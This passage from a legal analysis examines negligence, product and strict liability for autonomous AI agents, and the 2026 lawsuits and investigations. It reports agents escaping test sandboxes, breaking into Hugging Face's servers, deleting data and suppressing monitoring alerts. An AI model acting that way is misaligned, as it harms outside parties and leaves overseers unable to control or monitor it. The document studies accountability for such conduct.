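Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause alone, because juries can already give both sides a fair hearing on the facts. The problem is that a judge may dismiss the case first. The proposal therefore treats states differently according to how they now decide whether a developer owes a duty:

- **States such as Oregon** in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable. Abungu would change nothing there.
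- **States such as Iowa and Nebraska** presume a duty but let reasons of public policy override it. Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security.
- **States such as New York** examine the particular facts. Abungu would have their judges accept that any personal injury is foreseeable if it results from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction.

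In the hospital case, the developer might argue that the mistake emerged from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that nobody could have predicted. A New York judge might accept this and dismiss the claim. Under the proposal, the patient's family would only have to show that the agent's malfunction killed him, and a jury would then decide whether the developer had been careful. Kentucky's courts set a partial precedent when they moved towards broad categories, mainly because judges had been dismissing too many cases.

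Abungu justifies this by arguing that developers chose to build opaque agents. That argument is doubtful for general-purpose agents, which have no transparent substitute. The proposal could rest instead on the claim that juries are better placed than judges to decide whether a developer should have expected a particular failure.

The proposal covers only claims against developers for personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents. It would not help the storage company, which lost data, or Hugging Face, whose servers the agents broke into.

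### Weil, Herbosch and Kolt

Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu builds on, focuses on proximate cause. Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. This would help the patient's family if the developer told the jury that the agent's mistake was too strange for the developer to be held liable. But a judge would first have to find that the developer owed the patient a duty.

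Maarten Herbosch sees less need for change. As Abungu summarises the argument, ordinary negligence law can handle AI's unpredictability with a few adjustments, as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Including users is sensible because the storage company, which was a user, was better placed than any developer to know where its backups were.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* compares AI agents with people who act on somebody else's behalf. Employers and clients have long had trouble with human agents who know more than they do and use their discretion badly. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on AI agents that make opaque decisions very quickly, and recommends making agents' activities more visible as well as developing liability rules. Better records would give a court more evidence from before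 the harm, though the court would still have to decide which harms were foreseeable.

Weil, Herbosch and Abungu all prefer to ask about the type of harm instead of the path to it, but none of them settles how broadly to describe the type. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu cites, point out that it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable, so two judges might well disagree about the same accident.

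### Objections to a broader duty

One objection is that developers could face almost unlimited liability, because one fault in an agent sold to thousands of hospitals could injure patients in many of them. Abungu replies that the proposal excludes purely financial losses and that juries can still reject claims, but this limits the kinds of claims rather than their number.

Another objection is that the proposal would discourage useful research and products. Abungu thinks this is exaggerated because the proposal would affect only a small share of AI systems, and careful developers could still win in court. But winning before a jury is much more expensive than having a judge dismiss the case. A large AI company can afford that, while a small firm might decide not to sell scheduling software to hospitals at all. This is the best argument against the proposal, but its strength depends on how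 often courts now dismiss such claims, and there have been too few cases to tell.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object on fairness grounds that it is unreasonably burdensome to require people to prevent injuries they cannot foresee. They also argue that such a rule would not make anyone more careful, because nobody can take precautions against something they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability still protects defendants at the breach and proximate cause stages. The claim about precautions is also too strong, because delays and narrow credentials guard against mistakes nobody anticipated.

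### Design defects

A person injured by an agent may be able to sue over a defect in the product. American law recognises three kinds of defect: manufacturing mistakes, inadequate warnings and bad design. A design defect affects every copy, as when a company sells an agent that can delete any storage volume immediately.

Many American courts use the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law published in 1998. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and not using it made the product "not reasonably safe". The plaintiff usually has to show that the alternative was practical and would have prevented or reduced the harm. The court then compares the two designs' costs, usefulness and dangers. This comparison is close to the Hand formula, although lawyers often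 call product liability "strict".

A plaintiff who proposed a transparent model would probably lose, because no practical one exists. A better proposal would be the same agent with a delay, narrower credentials or an approval step. The strongest alternative design is one that the defendant already uses. Railway's dashboard, for example, already had the delay that its older interface lacked, so a lawyer would not have to speculate about whether Railway could build a safer design.

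California does not always require the plaintiff to propose an alternative design. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a plaintiff can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps plaintiffs who cannot inspect the inner workings of an AI system.

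People are already suing over chatbots under both product liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint filed in California, alleges defective design under both. In another case, Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) argues that a user's mental health crisis was a foreseeable result of how OpenAI designed and tested ChatGPT. Abungu sees growing openness to treating AI systems as products, citing a 2025 ruling in the chatbot case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

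Product liability fits the cases in earlier sections less well. American courts generally leave a business's purely financial losses to contract law, which would be an obstacle for PocketOS and the storage company. Product liability is also hard to apply to the July break-in, because those agents were being tested inside OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" the model responsible, but a court would need more precise language because whether product law applies can depend on whether the company supplied a product to anyone.

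### Product liability and foreseeable misuse in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

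A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, how it may interact with other products, and whether it can keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A developer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that its agent behaved unexpectedly.

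Foreseeability matters again in one of the defences. Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what was generally known, so a company could not use it just because it hadn't read the research. A developer that keeps updating its agent may have to keep up with new knowledge, because the product remains under its control.

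The directive would not help the storage company, because only natural persons can claim under it. It also covers the destruction of data only if the data are not used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deleted the family photographs might have a claim.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in medicine or hiring, to assess the risks of normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" before anyone is hurt. The Act defines this misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If the instructions for a hospital's scheduling agent require a nurse to confirm every change, the developer should still consider what will happen when busy nurses confirm changes without reading them.

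This term fits poorly when an agent goes outside its task while people are using it as intended. The Act covers that problem separately, by requiring providers to identify the foreseeable risks that normal use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary agent for reducing a storage bill would probably not count as one.

### The case for strict liability

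Under full strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts should apply this rule to advanced AI. The courts already apply it to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, where debris may land somewhere unexpected even if the crew does everything right.

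Porcaro argues that advanced models can now break into computer systems and that, because safeguards will always be imperfect, some of the danger will remain however careful developers are. Porcaro therefore thinks the companies that profit from the models should pay for the damage. Both the company that hosts a model and the one that uses it could be liable, and a victim could recover the whole loss from either. Judges and juries would no longer have to work out what reasonable care means in a field where the research changes every few months.

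In the storage example, the court would not have to decide whether the chance was 1% or 0.1%, because the contractor would owe $10 million either way. The contractor would still have to estimate the chance beforehand. Buying the $40,000 precaution would save it money on average if the chance were 1%, but not if it were 0.1%, when the expected loss without the precaution would be only $10,000. Strict liability would therefore lead to the same precautions as a perfectly accurate negligence rule, but the contractor would bear the remaining losses and the cost of any mistake in its estimate.

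Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for activities that threaten physical harm, whereas most damage by agents so far has been to data. Another difficulty is that the rule still depends on foreseeability, though of the risk from the activity as a whole rather than of the particular incident. Under the usual American test, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care.

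The test also makes it harder to use the 2026 break-ins as evidence that AI is ultrahazardous. Blasting is ultrahazardous because care cannot make it safe, but care would probably have prevented several of the break-ins. Evidence that the defendants were careless therefore makes their cases less useful for showing that AI is dangerous even when used carefully.

### The case for keeping negligence

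In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main source of liability for developers of general-purpose models. One reason is that negligence is flexible, which matters because the same model may write software, advise patients and run other programs. Another is that it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer.

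Suppose that releasing an agent would earn its developer $5 million, give everyone else $20 million in benefits, and cause $8 million of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $3 million by releasing the agent and so would keep it off the market, although the total benefits exceed the harm by $17 million. Under negligence, a careful developer could release it and keep the $5 million. But the injured would then bear the $8 million themselves, unless they had insurance or the government compensated them.

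Ramakrishnan's defence is qualified, and two of the proposed changes would make negligence law much stricter. At present, somebody who suffers only financial or emotional harm often has no claim. Ramakrishnan would allow a claim if a model's behaviour closely resembled serious wrongdoing by a person. A company might then have a claim if an agent broke into its servers, even if the break-in caused no injury or physical damage.

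The other change is a "malfunction doctrine", adapted from product liability. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people were entitled to expect, the case could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would help victims who cannot inspect a developer's records. Hugging Face, for example, would not have to start by identifying which OpenAI teams should have done what in June. Developers could still defend themselves by showing the jury that they had been careful, which they could not do under strict liability.

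This seems to suit most of the 2026 cases better than strict liability does, since the main difficulty in them is finding out what the developer knew. Strict liability works better when a careful developer's agent still causes serious harm, which may happen more often as agents become more capable.

### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data, and agents that escaped their sandboxes. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

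The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to companies describing agents as if they were people who could take the blame. He said in September that if somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson is right that an agent cannot pay damages, but his comparison leaves out the harder case, in which an agent does something nobody told it to do, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company can still be responsible in that case, but that conclusion needs a reason, such as a foreseeable danger or a rule of strict liability.

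Hacking laws raise a different problem because they often depend on intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that these laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main federal law, for example, requires somebody to "intentionally access" a computer, and a company may have been negligent or even reckless about a break-in without intending it.

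A private lawsuit now tests this point under California law. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. LASST points out in its complaint that OpenAI disabled safeguards and gave its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Those facts support a claim that the break-in was foreseeable, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about it. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the claims "without merit", according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*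 (Constantin, 2026).

LASST also relies on a California law that took effect in January. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law's central rule, which bars defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so OpenAI can argue that it had no reason to expect what its agents did.

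California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November. The complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its models did not behave predictably. The state thus treats unpredictability as evidence against the company rather than as an excuse.

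The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes. A company that ignored a sign it had understood may have been reckless, while one that missed the sign was at most negligent. OpenAI's account suggests that some staff saw the signs and others did not, so the court may have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports an allegation that the company's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. That could be strong evidence of foreseeability, depending on when the escapes happened and when OpenAI found out. Fifty escapes that staff knew about in June would be damning, but if investigators found them in old logs in September, they would be evidence about OpenAI's monitoring much more than about what it should have expected on 7 July.

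California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its safety. It is not claiming damages for an injured person. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a reasonable complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but a weaker defence in court, because a danger that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

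Other states have sued OpenAI mainly over chatbots. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, mentions suits in eight states over matters such as dangerous medical advice. Florida's complaint combines negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Lawyers often plead several theories at once so that a claim can survive if a court rejects one of them. Lotz reports that in September Florida also asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

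Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in are at an early stage, so they show how lawyers argue about foreseeability but don't yet show how courts will decide.

### How published incidents affect later cases

By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all published accounts of agents attacking outsiders during tests, along with precautions that might have prevented the attacks. A company that left its test machines connected to the internet that month could not convincingly say that it had not heard of such attacks, although it could have said so in January.

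In a negligence case, these reports would raise the probability of harm that a reasonable developer should have used in the Hand formula. If they raised it from 0.1% to 1%, the contractor in the storage example would be judged careless instead of careful for the same conduct. In an EU product case, they would make it harder to claim that nobody could have discovered the danger. The reports are strongest as evidence against developers with similar systems. An account of agents escaping from a hacking test should worry anyone who runs such tests, but it gives a hospital much less reason to expect that its scheduling agent will misjudge a heart patient.

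Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although the public depends on them to do so. California's complaint illustrates the problem, because the state would have had less to cite if OpenAI had not investigated and reported these risks. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and the company's later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

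In American courts, plaintiffs generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault. This rule does not usually cover a published account of what went wrong. Courts can reduce the advantage of not investigating risks by treating that failure as carelessness in itself, but a plaintiff must first find out about it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and that the government or independent experts should have the power to check that developers are investigating these risks properly.
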